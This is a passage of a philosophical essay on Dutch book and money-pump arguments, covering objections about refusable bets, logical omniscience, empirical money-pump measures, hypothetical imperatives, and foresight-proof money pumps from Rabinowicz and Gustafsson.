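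The calculation changes for an agent that announces its prices and trades in any quantity. In an example from Skyrms, a bookie prices two contracts at 1 ounce of gold each. One pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins a race, and the other pays the same if Molly wins. The bookie prices a contract on "Stewball or Molly" at 4 ounces. A customer with 2 ounces can buy one of each single contract, sell the bookie a combined contract for 4 ounces, and then repeat the trade at twice the size. After ten rounds, the customer has 2,048 ounces. One such customer is enough to ruin the bookie, even though most customers are harmless.

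But an agent doesn't have to trade in every quantity offered, or at all. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, imagine staking 2 dollars to win 1 on heads, and 2 dollars to win 1 on tails. Anyone who makes both bets loses a dollar, whatever they believe about the coin. Deductive logic alone shows this, so even an agent with incoherent credences has a reason to refuse the pair if it would rather not lose a dollar. A pragmatist could add the premise that agents always take bets they consider fair, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this premise is false.

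Hájek describes this kind of refusal as the masking of one disposition by another. A fragile glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, though it doesn't break when someone drops it. Likewise, the agent in the election example is disposed to accept each of the three bets, and it may also be disposed to work out their combined result. When a bookie offers all three, the second disposition stops the agent from acting on the first. The agent keeps its money, but its betting prices are still 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70.

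Masking protects an agent only if it notices that the bets are related. If the offers come months apart, from different people and in different words, it has to check each new bet against all its earlier ones. If it always does this, then after selling tickets on A and B for 0.30 each, it will refuse to pay more than 0.60 for a ticket on "A or B". At least after those first two sales, it behaves like an agent with coherent prices, and it has done much of the work that coherence would have required.

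Even an agent that cares only about money has a reason to refuse bets at its own credences. As Bacchus and colleagues point out, a bet ties up money until someone settles it. Suppose a coin toss will take place in a year, and the agent could earn 4 percent interest in the meantime. A ticket that pays 1 on heads is then worth about 0.48 to it today, and so is a ticket on tails. If it sells both, it receives 0.96 now and must pay out 1 in a year. The usual definition counts the 0.04 difference as a sure loss, but it is the interest on a loan.

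### Bookies who would need a proof

Some incoherent credences are safe because nobody knows how to exploit them. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the axioms require credence 1 in every necessary truth, someone who gave the theorem a credence of 0.80 in 1990 was incoherent. A bookie could have bought a ticket from them for 0.80 that was certain to pay 1, but in 1990 no bookie could have known whether to buy or sell.

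According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kennedy and Chihara (1979) argued in *The Dutch book argument* that even an agent forced to bet at its posted prices may escape a Dutch book if making one requires knowing some very complicated logical truth. No general procedure can decide whether a sentence is a logical truth, so no bookie who follows a fixed method can find every mistake about logical truths.

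A defender of the argument can limit the requirement of credence 1 to the tautologies of elementary logic, which anyone can check by going through every way of assigning true or false to the simple propositions in them. But a sentence built from 300 simple propositions has 2³⁰⁰ such assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*In Defence of the Dutch Book Argument* answers Kennedy and Chihara by assuming that the opponent knows nothing the agent doesn't. This creates a problem for the pragmatic reading, because if the opponent is also no better at logic, the agent can generally spot any mistake the opponent can and refuse the bets. Reliable exploitation therefore needs an opponent who knows the same facts but reasons better or faster, or an agent who doesn't check. Such opponents exist in financial markets but are rare in most of life.

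### What coherence costs

Posting coherent prices insures an agent against the worst case, but Bacchus and colleagues argue that an agent may reasonably go without this insurance. They think that acting as if a clever and malicious bettor were always waiting is closer to paranoia than to rationality. In their example, someone thinks a proposition is 30 to 40 percent likely but knows that hardly anyone wants to bet against it. This person can profit by offering even money, since nearly all the customers will bet that the proposition is true.

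Incoherent prices can be profitable. Suppose a bookmaker has coherent credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.60 in A, B and "A or B", but sets the price of "A or B" at 0.70 because supporters of the two candidates will pay it. Each customer can trade only one ticket of each kind. A clever customer can gain 0.10 by buying tickets on A and B for 0.30 each and selling the bookmaker a ticket on "A or B" for 0.70. But for every such customer, fifty supporters buy a ticket on "A or B", and the bookmaker expects to make 0.10 on each, for an average net gain of 4.90. Lowering the price to 0.60 would save the bookmaker the 0.10 but give up the expected 5.00 from supporters.

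This example is about posted prices, and the bookmaker's credences are coherent. Making credences coherent also takes effort, because an agent has to compare each opinion with all the others it bears on. Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that for most people, trying to remove every such inconsistency would be hopeless and counterproductive. An agent could avoid some inconsistencies by refusing to form opinions on difficult questions, but Vineberg doesn't consider such an agent more rational than one who weighs incomplete evidence and ends up less than certain of a logical truth.

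### Whether the possibility of loss is enough

Pragmatists can reply that they claim only that incoherence leaves an agent open to a sure loss and coherence doesn't, not that an incoherent agent will lose. Bacchus and colleagues answer that, for practical purposes, the possibility of having a book made against you is hard to distinguish from the possibility of losing your bets, which almost everyone who gambles faces.

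The two claims do differ, because a coherent agent that loses a fair bet might have won it, whereas the incoherent agent's three bets lose 0.10 whoever wins the election. But the difference matters in practice only if someone offers the three bets and the agent takes them. If coherence took no effort, and hostile bookies were even slightly more common than generous ones, the agent would have a reason to become coherent. If it does take effort, the agent has to weigh that effort against an expected loss that may be 1 cent a year.

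Schwarz's reply, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, introduces an agent Y, who shares the credences of the incoherent agent X and takes the losing bets in X's place. It therefore doesn't matter whether X ever meets a bookie or would refuse his offers. But X's own prospects also play no part in the argument. It treats Y's loss as evidence that the credences X and Y share are at fault, so it defends coherence but not the view that X should be coherent to avoid losing money.

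Schwarz also has to deal with propositions that nobody could settle a bet on. He quotes Richard Jeffrey's remark that a ticket on a hypothesis about distant planets may never pay out in one's lifetime. Jeffrey thought that the laws of probability ought to be the same for planets as for ball games, so an argument about ball games would justify them for both. Schwarz adds that incoherence tends to spread, since someone who violates additivity for one pair of propositions will violate it for many related ones. It would therefore take careful arrangement to confine all the violations to propositions that no bookie could settle bets on.

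### Bets against the weather

Ramsey's remark that going to the station is a bet that the train will run suggests a different reply. An agent can bet without a human opponent, and the traveler can't avoid betting by staying at home, since that means giving up the trip. This answers the complaints that bookies are rare and that an agent can turn them down.

A traveler who goes to the station is in effect betting that the train will run, but the railway doesn't study the traveler's credences and set the terms of the bet accordingly. A Dutch book requires a particular set of bets, each in a particular direction, and ordinary life supplies such a set only by chance. It can also supply the same bets in reverse, which would give the agent a sure gain. So everyday uncertainty can replace the bookie as a source of bets, but it doesn't select the ones that guarantee a loss.

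A better version of the reply uses cases in which the agent passes up a better option. Armendt's homeowner would pay up to 70 dollars for a policy against fire and flood, but only 30 dollars for each of two policies that together cover the same risks. Suppose an insurer sells the single policy for 65 dollars and the other two for 31 dollars each. The homeowner rejects the two policies as overpriced and buys the single one, spending 65 dollars on cover that was available for 62. The insurer may not know that anyone would make this mistake. Pettigrew makes the same point about dominated options with the example of Cináed, who takes a certain 0.90 over an option that would pay at least 1.00, although nobody is trying to exploit him.

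This reply doesn't require a bookie, and the agent can't avoid the loss by refusing, because refusing causes it. But the reply depends on how often an agent faces such a choice and how much it loses each time.

### What the depragmatized readings avoid, and at what price

Skyrms describes two ways to study the Dutch book theorem. One is to develop a theory of how best to post odds. This would be extremely complicated, because the best odds depend on what the bookie knows about the customers and may differ greatly from the bookie's credences. The other is to look for a deeper inconsistency that explains why a Dutch book is possible. He warns against mixing the two by using the cunning bettor as a bogeyman to frighten people into obeying the laws of probability.

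Armendt says that objections about missing bookies "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". He judges the betting story by how well it represents the agent, for example whether wagers are a good model of choices made with imperfect knowledge and payoffs a good model of the agent's interests. An agent that does the calculation in time to avoid a loss still values the same payoff at both 0.60 and 0.70. On Christensen's version, too, the odds are defective whether or not anyone exploits them.

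This reply means the argument can no longer rely on a bookie to force bets. Under forced betting, the agent has to sell tickets on A and B for 0.30 each, even if it thinks the pair is worth 0.70. Without compulsion, it can refuse to sell both for 0.60, and the depragmatized argument then needs the disputed package principle to show that anything is wrong with the agent.

The readings also don't escape Kennedy and Chihara's difficulty entirely. In 1990, nobody could have worked out how to exploit a credence of 0.80 in Fermat's Last Theorem. A defender can say that an ideal reasoner could have, but then the standard is one for ideal reasoners, and it is unclear how strongly it counts against a person who had no way of finding the proof. Armendt treats consistency as a norm in its own right, which also gives a less concrete answer to someone who asks why they should care about a harmless inconsistency.

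### Money pumps in the laboratory

Whether incoherence costs people money is partly an empirical question, which economists have studied through a pattern called preference reversal. Many people choose a safe gamble, with a high chance of a small prize, over a risky one, with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the risky one. Someone with this pattern who values the safe gamble at 3.50 dollars and the risky one at 4.50 will buy the risky gamble for 4.50, swap it for the safe one, and sell that for 3.50, ending up with no gamble and 1 dollar less.

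In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) found that subjects' preference reversals subsided when they faced money-pump trades. This supports the pragmatic reading in one respect, because it shows that people can be money-pumped and that they recognize the loss as a reason to change. But it also suggests that an exploiter can't keep exploiting people this way for long. The change in behavior also doesn't show that the subjects' valuations became coherent, since they may only have learned to work out the result of a trade before accepting it.

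The type of task affects reversals, as losses do. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) found, in both markets and individual decisions, that people reversed their preferences less often in choice tasks than in pricing tasks. Some of the incoherence therefore seems to come from asking people for a price, which is how Dutch book arguments measure belief.

### How much a shopper could lose

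In a laboratory, the experimenter acts as the bookie. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead estimated how much a trader could extract from people doing ordinary food shopping. Their money pump index expresses that amount as a share of what the shopper spent.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with invented prices in which a shopper buys one basket of goods, then a different basket on a later trip, after prices have changed.

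| | Cost of basket 1 | Cost of basket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First trip | 11 (bought) | 8 |
| Second trip | 7 | 9 (bought) |

On the first trip, the shopper paid 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 cost only 8. On the second, they paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 cost only 7. These choices conflict, since each suggests that the shopper prefers the basket they bought to the other. A trader able to buy each basket at the other trip's prices would pay 7 + 8 = 15 and could sell them to the shopper for 11 + 9 = 20. The trader's profit is 5, so the index is 5/20, or 0.25.

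The shopper has wasted money even if there is no such trader. If they like basket 1 at least as much as basket 2, they could have saved 2 on the second trip. If they like basket 2 at least as much, they could have saved 3 on the first. Either way, the waste is at least 2 out of 20. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) study in general how the amount a trader could pump from a consumer relates to how far the consumer falls short of maximizing utility. This argument is the strongest support for the pragmatist's claim that losses don't require an opponent, but it assumes that the shopper's tastes stayed the same between trips. Someone who buys ice cream in July and soup in January has not made a mistake.

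Echenique and colleagues found many violations of the axioms of consistent choice in their records of household food spending, but the index was small for most violations. Because records of behavior contain errors, they also use the index as a statistical test, and they conclude that the data don't justify rejecting the hypothesis that the consumers are rational. A 2010 version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data*, describes most households as close to rational but not fully rational.

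Summarizing a household's purchases in one number is hard because each cycle, a set of shopping trips whose choices go round in a circle, has its own index. With 25 trips, there are about 1.18 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. In a comment that shares the title of the 2011 paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median over all cycles are too hard to compute for large data sets. Researchers therefore often looked only at short cycles, even though longer ones might have been more costly.

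Kader found a way round this. A random ordering of n trips yields a set of (n − 1)² basic cycles, 576 for 25 trips, from which one can build all the others. The method samples many orderings, sets the index to zero for cycles that involve no inconsistency, and corrects for short cycles coming up more often than long ones. Kader applied it to the 396 households in the same data whose purchases violate the axioms. The estimates took seconds and closely match the earlier figures from cycles of up to four trips.

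The losses from these inconsistencies therefore stay small even when long cycles are included. On the pragmatic reading, an inconsistency is only as bad as the loss it exposes one to, so the households' faults are mostly minor. To collect even these small sums, a trader would also need access to both sets of prices and a shopper willing to buy from him.

### Competition between exploiters

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, argue that competition helps protect exploitable people from others seeking a profit. Consumers in their model may have unusual preferences over time and mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior. A monopolist could exploit some of them, but in a competitive equilibrium no consumer takes part in a series of trades that leaves them strictly worse off.

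The fruit trader example shows roughly how this can happen, though cyclic preferences over fruit are not the kind that Laibson and Yariv model. The trader charges an agent 1 cent for each swap from apple to quince to pear and back to apple. If the swaps cost nothing to arrange, a rival can offer them for half a cent, and another for less, until the price is close to zero. The agent then keeps swapping but pays almost nothing for it.

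Suppose instead that each swap costs a trader a tenth of a cent to arrange. Competition can't push the price below that, so the agent loses 0.3 cents per round, and no trader profits. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) concludes that when trading has costs, Dutch books are plausible only if agents misjudge their own future behavior. An agent that foresees the whole cycle can decline the first swap.

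These results count against using market discipline to support the pragmatic reading. If competition protects incoherent traders, it also removes the losses that would give them a reason to change. The danger of incoherence then depends on whether the agent faces one seller or many, which has nothing to do with its credences or preferences. Skyrms's bookie differs because he sets his own prices and trades in any quantity. Competition among his customers doesn't protect him, since they all profit at the prices he posts.

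In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed research on people who violate coherence norms and found little evidence that the violations harm them. This is a serious problem for the claim that incoherent people generally do worse in life. It is less of a problem for the claim that incoherent agents do worse against a capable opponent they can't avoid, because few people in these studies face one. People who can refuse bad trades, learn from their first few losses and choose between competing sellers could lose little through incoherence, even if a monopolist who knew all their prices could take a great deal from them.

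## Whether avoiding loss supports only hypothetical imperatives

Even an agent that meets a capable bookie needs a reason to mind losing to him. "Make your prices add up if you want to keep your money" is good advice for an agent that wants to keep its money, but an agent that doesn't can ignore it. Immanuel Kant called requirements of this kind hypothetical imperatives, because they bind an agent only if it has a certain aim. A categorical imperative binds an agent whatever its aims, and Kant thought the duty not to make lying promises was one.

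Defenders of the probability axioms usually intend them to be categorical. If a miser and someone who gives all their money away both had credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70, these defenders would find the same fault with both. Critics of the pragmatic reading object that the threat of a sure loss supports only a hypothetical imperative, to be coherent if you care about the stakes and expect someone to exploit you.

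### Losses in whatever the agent values

Pragmatists can reply that the stakes don't have to be money. Suppose a conservationist with the election prices cares only about saving forest. A bookie who owns land offers to trade tickets with her, each worth 1,000 hectares of protected forest if it wins. She buys the ticket on "A or B" for 700 hectares and sells the tickets on A and B for 300 each, so she ends up 100 hectares short whoever wins the election. Since a bookie could deal in anything an agent wants more of, every agent with aims seems to have a reason to be coherent.

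This answers the complaint that the argument applies only to greedy people, but it doesn't make the requirement categorical. Kant held that all human beings want to be happy, yet he classed advice on how to become happy as hypothetical because its force comes from that wish. But a requirement that applies to everyone who has aims may be all a pragmatist needs. The Zen monk who wants nothing would be exempt, which a pragmatist can accept, since nothing can go badly by the monk's own standards.

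The requirement also depends on things other than the agent's aims, such as the opportunity for exploitation. Besides a bookie, the argument now needs goods that the agent values the way a simple agent values money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilities are not objective commodities. Someone whose only aim is to keep a promise to a dead friend doesn't want more and more units of anything, so it is hard to see what currency a bookie could use.

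Becoming coherent can also set back the ends an agent cares about. If a conservationist would need a week each year to check her opinions against one another, and could spend that week restoring forest, her love of forests may be a reason to stay incoherent.

An agent's aims can also favor incoherence directly. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, imagines that having contradictory beliefs might prevent a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that cares only about money and lives among "Czech bookies", who offer it only sets of bets that guarantee it a gain. If a sure loss counts against incoherence because it frustrates the agent's aims, these benefits must count in favor of incoherence.

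### Deciding on one offer at a time

The argument also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints*, argues that a bookie can exploit someone competent in logic and mathematics only if that person decides on the offers separately. An agent that considers the three election bets together might take one or two of them but would never take all three. Rabinowicz calls such an agent "unified" and uses "disunified" for one that decides on each offer separately. He therefore reads Dutch books and money pumps as conditional recommendations to be coherent if you want to be able to decide on offers separately.

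Underpricing a tautology isn't an exception, even though a single bet is enough to cause the loss. An agent that sells for 0.90 a ticket certain to pay 1 has either failed to recognize the tautology or doesn't mind losing, so it isn't the competent agent Rabinowicz has in mind.

On this view, the reason to be coherent is only as strong as the reason to decide on bets one at a time. An agent offered three bets at once can easily add them up, and has to ignore the other two to consider each one alone. Deciding today on every offer that will arrive over the next ten years is far harder, and the agent may be unable to ensure that it will later keep to the decision. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, concludes that the classic Dutch books, which consist of simultaneous bets, give a weaker reason for coherence than those that spread the bets over time.

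But Dutch books spread over time also support some dubious requirements. One is the Principle of Reflection, on which an agent's present credences should defer to its future ones. If the agent supposes that its future credence in A will be at most 1/2, its present credence in A, on that supposition, should also be at most 1/2. Now suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that someone will brainwash it into a credence of 1/2 or less in A, and that A would still be 3/4 likely if this happened. These opinions violate Reflection, and a bookie can exploit them with three bets:

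1. Today the agent pays 1 for a ticket that pays 5 if the brainwashing happens.
2. Today it also pays 15 for a ticket that pays 20 if A is true, with a refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen.
3. If the brainwashing happens, the bookie later offers 10 for a ticket on A that pays 20, and the agent, now doubtful about A, sells it.

Without the brainwashing, the agent loses the 1 it paid for the first ticket. With it, the agent gains 4 on the first ticket but loses 5 by buying a ticket on A for 15 and selling one for 10, for a net loss of 1. Foreseeing this isn't enough to protect the agent. If the bookie will make the later offer whether or not the agent bets today, and adds a tiny bonus to every bet, then by refusing today's bets the agent only loses today's bonuses.

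The agent would avoid the loss if it trusted its brainwashed future self, but it has no good reason to trust it. In *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz denies that Reflection is inherently a requirement of rationality. He thinks transitivity and the probability axioms have a strong claim to be such requirements, but that their defenders have to argue for this in some other way.

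Isaac Levi, to whom that paper replies, compared the losses in such schemes to a tax. In the money pump he discusses, a trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, so even agents that look ahead lose money. An agent with cyclic preferences pays for each swap, but at each point it can only trade or refuse, and it takes the option with the better outcome. Levi concluded that it never chooses an option that is worse than another available to it. Changing its preferences to avoid the tax would be like deciding that the grapes one can't reach are sour. Rabinowicz also uses the tax comparison, treating coherence as a way to avoid the tax on piecemeal decisions. He agrees with Levi that it is unreasonable to avoid tax no matter what that requires.

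Levi and Rabinowicz disagree about whether deciding piecemeal is itself irrational. Levi thinks it is, because an agent that decides on each bet separately ignores an option it has, such as refusing them all. If he is right, the loss comes from how the agent decides and gives it no reason to change its credences. Rabinowicz replies that everyone ignores options most of the time, since any option has more detailed versions. He suggests that the options an agent considers should cover every case, and that if one of them is certain to turn out worse than some available option, the agent should also consider an option that is certain to turn out better than it. An agent deciding on a single bet can meet both conditions, since it is considering neither taking all three bets nor refusing all three. Rabinowicz seems right about people, who would never finish deciding anything if they had to examine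 every combination. If so, nearly everyone decides piecemeal, and the recommendation applies widely even though it is conditional.

### Reasons for beliefs and reasons for refusing trades

Two other objections are often confused with the charge that the requirement depends on an aim. One is that a practical benefit is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. The other is that the threat of loss gives the agent a reason to act differently but not to think differently.

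Suppose an eccentric will pay you a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even. You then have a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to take a pill that would produce it. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for belief, because the money is not evidence about the stars. The problem is not that the reason depends on your aims. If the eccentric instead threatened to kill a hostage unless you formed the belief, you might have a moral duty to acquire it, whatever you wanted, but you would still have no evidence for it. Conversely, a gambler may read opinion polls only because she wants to win a bet, but the polls are still evidence about the election.

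According to this objection, the prospect of losing 0.10 is like the eccentric's money. Christensen makes a similar point about the idea that coherence is valuable because it helps people have consistent preferences. Psychologists might discover that only people with paranoid delusions have preferences consistent enough to obey the axioms of utility theory. The delusions would then have practical value, but that wouldn't make them rational.

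Pragmatists answered the Thought Police example by saying that a Dutch book, unlike torture, harms the agent through the ordinary role of credences in guiding choices. The Reflection case makes this answer harder to accept, because the agent also loses by relying on its credences, although its distrust of its brainwashed self is reasonable. A pragmatist can blame the brainwashed credences and say that the election prices are different because the agent holds them all at once. This distinction seems fair, but it assumes that credences held at one time ought to fit together, which the sure loss was supposed to explain.

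The objection may be weaker for preferences, which, unlike beliefs, are not true or false. Even so, a good reason to prefer one university post to another is a feature of the posts, such as rank or salary. The department head's fees give Mr. S. a reason to get rid of the cycle in his preferences, but they don't help him decide whether rank matters more than pay.

The other complaint is that the loss comes from the trades, so an agent could keep its attitudes and decline some of them. This is a problem even if the agent wants to avoid the loss and practical reasons for belief are acceptable. Broome's means-end requirement is to intend whatever you believe is a necessary means to an end you intend. For an agent that intends to keep its money, coherent credences are usually sufficient but not necessary, since it could refuse one of the three bets instead. The agent is therefore required only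 to be coherent or to watch its trades, and it can choose whichever is easier. Coherence becomes necessary only if the agent can't keep track of its trades, perhaps because they are spread over years. Even an agent that has to bet can post coherent prices while keeping incoherent credences.

### The norm behind hypothetical imperatives

Hypothetical imperatives need some authority too, although critics who call a requirement "merely" hypothetical imply that it has less than a categorical one. Suppose someone wants to catch a train, knows that leaving by eight is the only way to do it, and stays in bed past eight while still wanting to catch it. They seem to have broken a principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. If this principle bound only people who wanted to follow it, a further principle would have to require those people to act on that want, and we could then ask whether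 the further principle also bound only people who wanted to follow it. So it seems some principle must bind people unconditionally.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that the traditional rationalist account of the instrumental principle can't explain how it could motivate anyone. She argues that the empiricist account, which follows David Hume, can't explain how it could guide anyone, because if a person's end is whatever their strongest desire makes them pursue, they can't fail to pursue it. Operationalists faced the same problem when they defined credences so that nobody could have incoherent ones. Korsgaard bases the principle on the agent's autonomy, or capacity to govern itself. She argues that reason can't require people to pursue their ends effectively unless it also requires them to have certain ends.

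If Korsgaard is right, changing the currency of the bets doesn't rescue the pragmatic argument. Wanting to save forests wouldn't by itself require the conservationist to avoid losing 100 hectares. A pragmatist would also need to show that there are ends a rational agent must have, and perhaps that saving forests serves one of them. None of the arguments for coherence discussed so far is meant to show this.

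Some philosophers accept that people ought to take the means to their ends but reject moral requirements, because they find it mysterious that anything could bind people regardless of their desires. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Jean Hampton argued that the requirement to take the means to one's ends also binds people in this way, so it is just as mysterious. Her argument helps the pragmatic reading, which then rests on a norm as categorical as the ones its critics want. But that norm requires coherence only where coherence is the means to one's ends.

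In Broome's formulation, rationality requires of everyone that, if they intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, they intend the means. This norm is unconditional, but a person can satisfy it by intending the means or by giving up the end. If the conservationist believed that only coherent credences would protect her forests, she could meet the requirement by becoming coherent or by no longer trying to protect forests. People who defend the probability axioms don't think that giving up an aim excuses incoherence.

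### Whether there is reason to be coherent as such

Even if rationality requires coherence whatever an agent wants, it may be unclear why anyone should do what rationality requires. Broome compares rationality with Catholicism, which requires people not to eat meat on Fridays. Eating meat on a Friday is incorrect by the rules of Catholicism, but one can ask whether there is any reason to follow them. Broome discusses requirements on beliefs and intentions, such as not having contradictory beliefs, but the same question arises for credences.

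He distinguishes three claims. The strong claim is that you ought to do whatever rationality requires, because rationality requires it. The medium claim is that the requirement is always a reason to do what it requires, though other reasons may outweigh it. The weak claim is that there is always some reason to do what rationality requires, though that reason may not be the requirement itself. If contradictory beliefs would prevent a war, the medium claim allows that you ought to have them. It would also suit most defenders of coherence, who could admit that costs and prizes sometimes outweigh the reason to be coherent.

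Broome finds no satisfactory argument even for the weak claim. He rejects the popular idea that being rational consists in responding correctly to reasons. If the fish on your plate contains salmonella, you have a reason not to eat it, but you can eat it without being irrational if nothing suggests that it's contaminated. Some philosophers say instead that rationality consists in responding to the reasons you believe you have. But you may believe in a reason that doesn't exist, so this doesn't guarantee a real reason to be rational. Broome also rejects a more general form of the pragmatic case for coherence, the argument that rationality is worth having because it helps people achieve what they ought to achieve.

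Despite this, Broome is inclined to accept the medium claim. In the *Précis* (2015) of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, he still believes that the requirements of rationality give people reasons, but he still can't demonstrate it. He notes that it is also notoriously hard to explain why there is a reason to do what morality requires, although there surely is one. In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2015), Shackel responds to Broome's objections and defends the view that rationality's authority derives from something else.

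Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no reason to be rational as such, and his Transparency Account tries to explain why there seems to be one. On this account, when someone violates a requirement of rationality, the pressure they feel to change comes from the reasons they believe they have. For example, a person who notices that her credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70 don't fit together may feel pressure because she thinks the polls support 0.60 for "A or B". The polls are then the only reason she sees for changing her mind, and she needs no further reason to make her credences fit together. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the Transparency Account fails and sketches an alternative on which rationality has real authority.

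Depragmatized readings handle the complaints about aims, wrong reasons and refusals better than the pragmatic reading does. An agent that values the same bargain at 0.60 and at 0.70 is inconsistent whether or not it wants money, the inconsistency is in its attitudes, and refusing to trade doesn't remove it. But these readings don't answer Broome's question, because Armendt treats the norm against double valuation as basic, and Christensen's argument rests on an intuition that beliefs ought to fit together.

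Both readings therefore rest on an undefended norm. The pragmatist assumes that agents ought to take the means to their ends, which few people dispute. Defenders of the depragmatized readings assume that an agent's credences or valuations ought to fit together in a certain way, which is close to what followers of Dempster–Shafer theory deny. This is a disadvantage in arguing with them, but it matters less in arguing with someone who accepts that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency and asks why they should care. That person could ask the same about contradictory beliefs, and Broome has no answer there either.

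A defender of the depragmatized readings could also make the weaker claim that incoherent credences are defective even if the agent has no reason to change them, just as a watch that loses a second a day is defective even if nobody has any reason to repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a similar conclusion. Given idealizing assumptions about how credences guide the evaluation of options, a Dutch book shows that incoherence is a defect in those evaluations, whether or not it is irrational.

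## Whether cyclic preferences are inconsistent apart from the loss

An agent that values one bargain at both 0.60 and 0.70 contradicts itself before anyone trades with it. It is less clear that an agent contradicts itself by preferring quince to apple, pear to quince and apple to pear, because it has compared three different pairs and reached one verdict on each. The pragmatic reading extends easily to these preferences, since the fruit trader takes 3 cents a round from this agent much as the bookie takes 0.10 from the other. A depragmatized reading requires a reason to think that the three preferences conflict even without a trader.

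Davidson and colleagues had an argument against cyclic preferences besides the money pump. They wanted formal conditions for rational choice, comparable to the conditions that logic sets for rational belief, and transitivity was one of them. Their first complaint about Mr. S. was that he can't choose rationally among the three university posts, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. They introduced the department head, who runs the money pump, only after that, though much of the later debate was about him.

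### An agent that looks ahead

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees "which way the wind is blowing" will refuse to go on trading. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz requires a convincing pump to work on an agent that knows everything the trader knows, including the trader's plan. Armendt sets much the same condition for cunning bettors.

Such an agent can use backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last offer, takes that as given when it considers the offer before, and so on back to the start. In the simple fruit pump, it faces these choices:

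```
Offer 1: a quince for the apple and 1 cent
|-- refuse: keeps the apple
|-- accept
    Offer 2: a pear for the quince and 1 cent
    |-- refuse: keeps the quince, has paid 1 cent
    |-- accept
        Offer 3: an apple for the pear and 1 cent
        |-- refuse: keeps the pear, has paid 2 cents
        |-- accept: has an apple, has paid 3 cents
```

The agent would accept offer 3, because it prefers an apple to a pear by more than a cent's worth. Accepting offer 2 would therefore leave it with an apple and 3 cents poorer, while refusing would leave it with a quince and 1 cent poorer. It prefers the latter, so it would refuse offer 2. Accepting offer 1 therefore gets it a quince for 1 cent, which it prefers to keeping its apple, so it trades once and stops. Rabinowicz shows that in pumps of this kind an agent with foresight always stops before completing the first round, however many goods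 the cycle contains.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

The agent escapes the loss because a single refusal ends the trading. In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a trader can prevent this by making three offers in all and repeating any offer the agent refuses. The outcome then depends only on how many times the agent trades: an apple for no trades, a quince and 1 cent less for one, a pear and 2 cents less for two, and an apple and 3 cents less for three. The agent prefers each of these outcomes to the one before, so it will accept the last offer whatever it did earlier. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to one more trade in total than refusing it, so the agent accepts that too, and the same reasoning applies to the first. It knows from the start that it will pay 3 cents to get its own apple back.

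This calculation assumes that the agent would still trust its own rationality after acting irrationally. Refusing the first offer would be a mistake, and an agent that had just made one mistake might reasonably expect others. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a pattern of expected mistakes that makes refusing the first offer the right choice, which stops the pump.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) try to remove this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The version in *Money-Pump Arguments* puts the payment first. The agent again starts with an apple, and the dealing ends once the agent accepts any offer.

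| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 1 cent and keep the apple | Apple, 1 cent poorer | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2. Swap the apple for a pear | Pear | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the apple for a quince | Quince | Apple, nothing paid |

At offer 3 the agent would take the quince. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between a pear now and a quince later, and the agent would take the pear. Offer 1 is then a choice between the apple less 1 cent and a pear, and the agent prefers the apple less 1 cent. So it pays a cent for an apple it could have kept by refusing all three offers.

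The agent needs much less trust in itself here, because backward induction tells it to end the dealing at every offer. Suppose it could refuse the first two offers without making a mistake. It would then still be rational at offer 3 and would take the quince. Since it could foresee this at offer 2, refusing the pear would have been a mistake after all. So at least one of the two refusals is a mistake. If the mistake were only at offer 2, a rational agent would take the pear there. But then refusing offer 1 would also be a mistake, because the agent would get a pear when it could have had the apple less 1 cent. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake.

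One might object that the agent did nothing wrong, since it couldn't make its later self refuse the quince and so never had the option of keeping the apple for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying the cent is sensible given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cycle prevents the agent from keeping the apple for free.

### From being pumped to being irrational

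An agent that pays the cent has lost something. Gustafsson needs three further principles to conclude that its preferences are irrational:

- What it is rational to do at some point depends only on the options that are still open.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free.
- If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

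The last principle answers the worry that an agent with cyclic preferences may never meet a trader. Gustafsson holds that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in, and does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm. The argument therefore falls somewhere between the pragmatic and depragmatized readings, because an agent that never meets a trader is still at fault, but its fault lies in what it would do if it met one.

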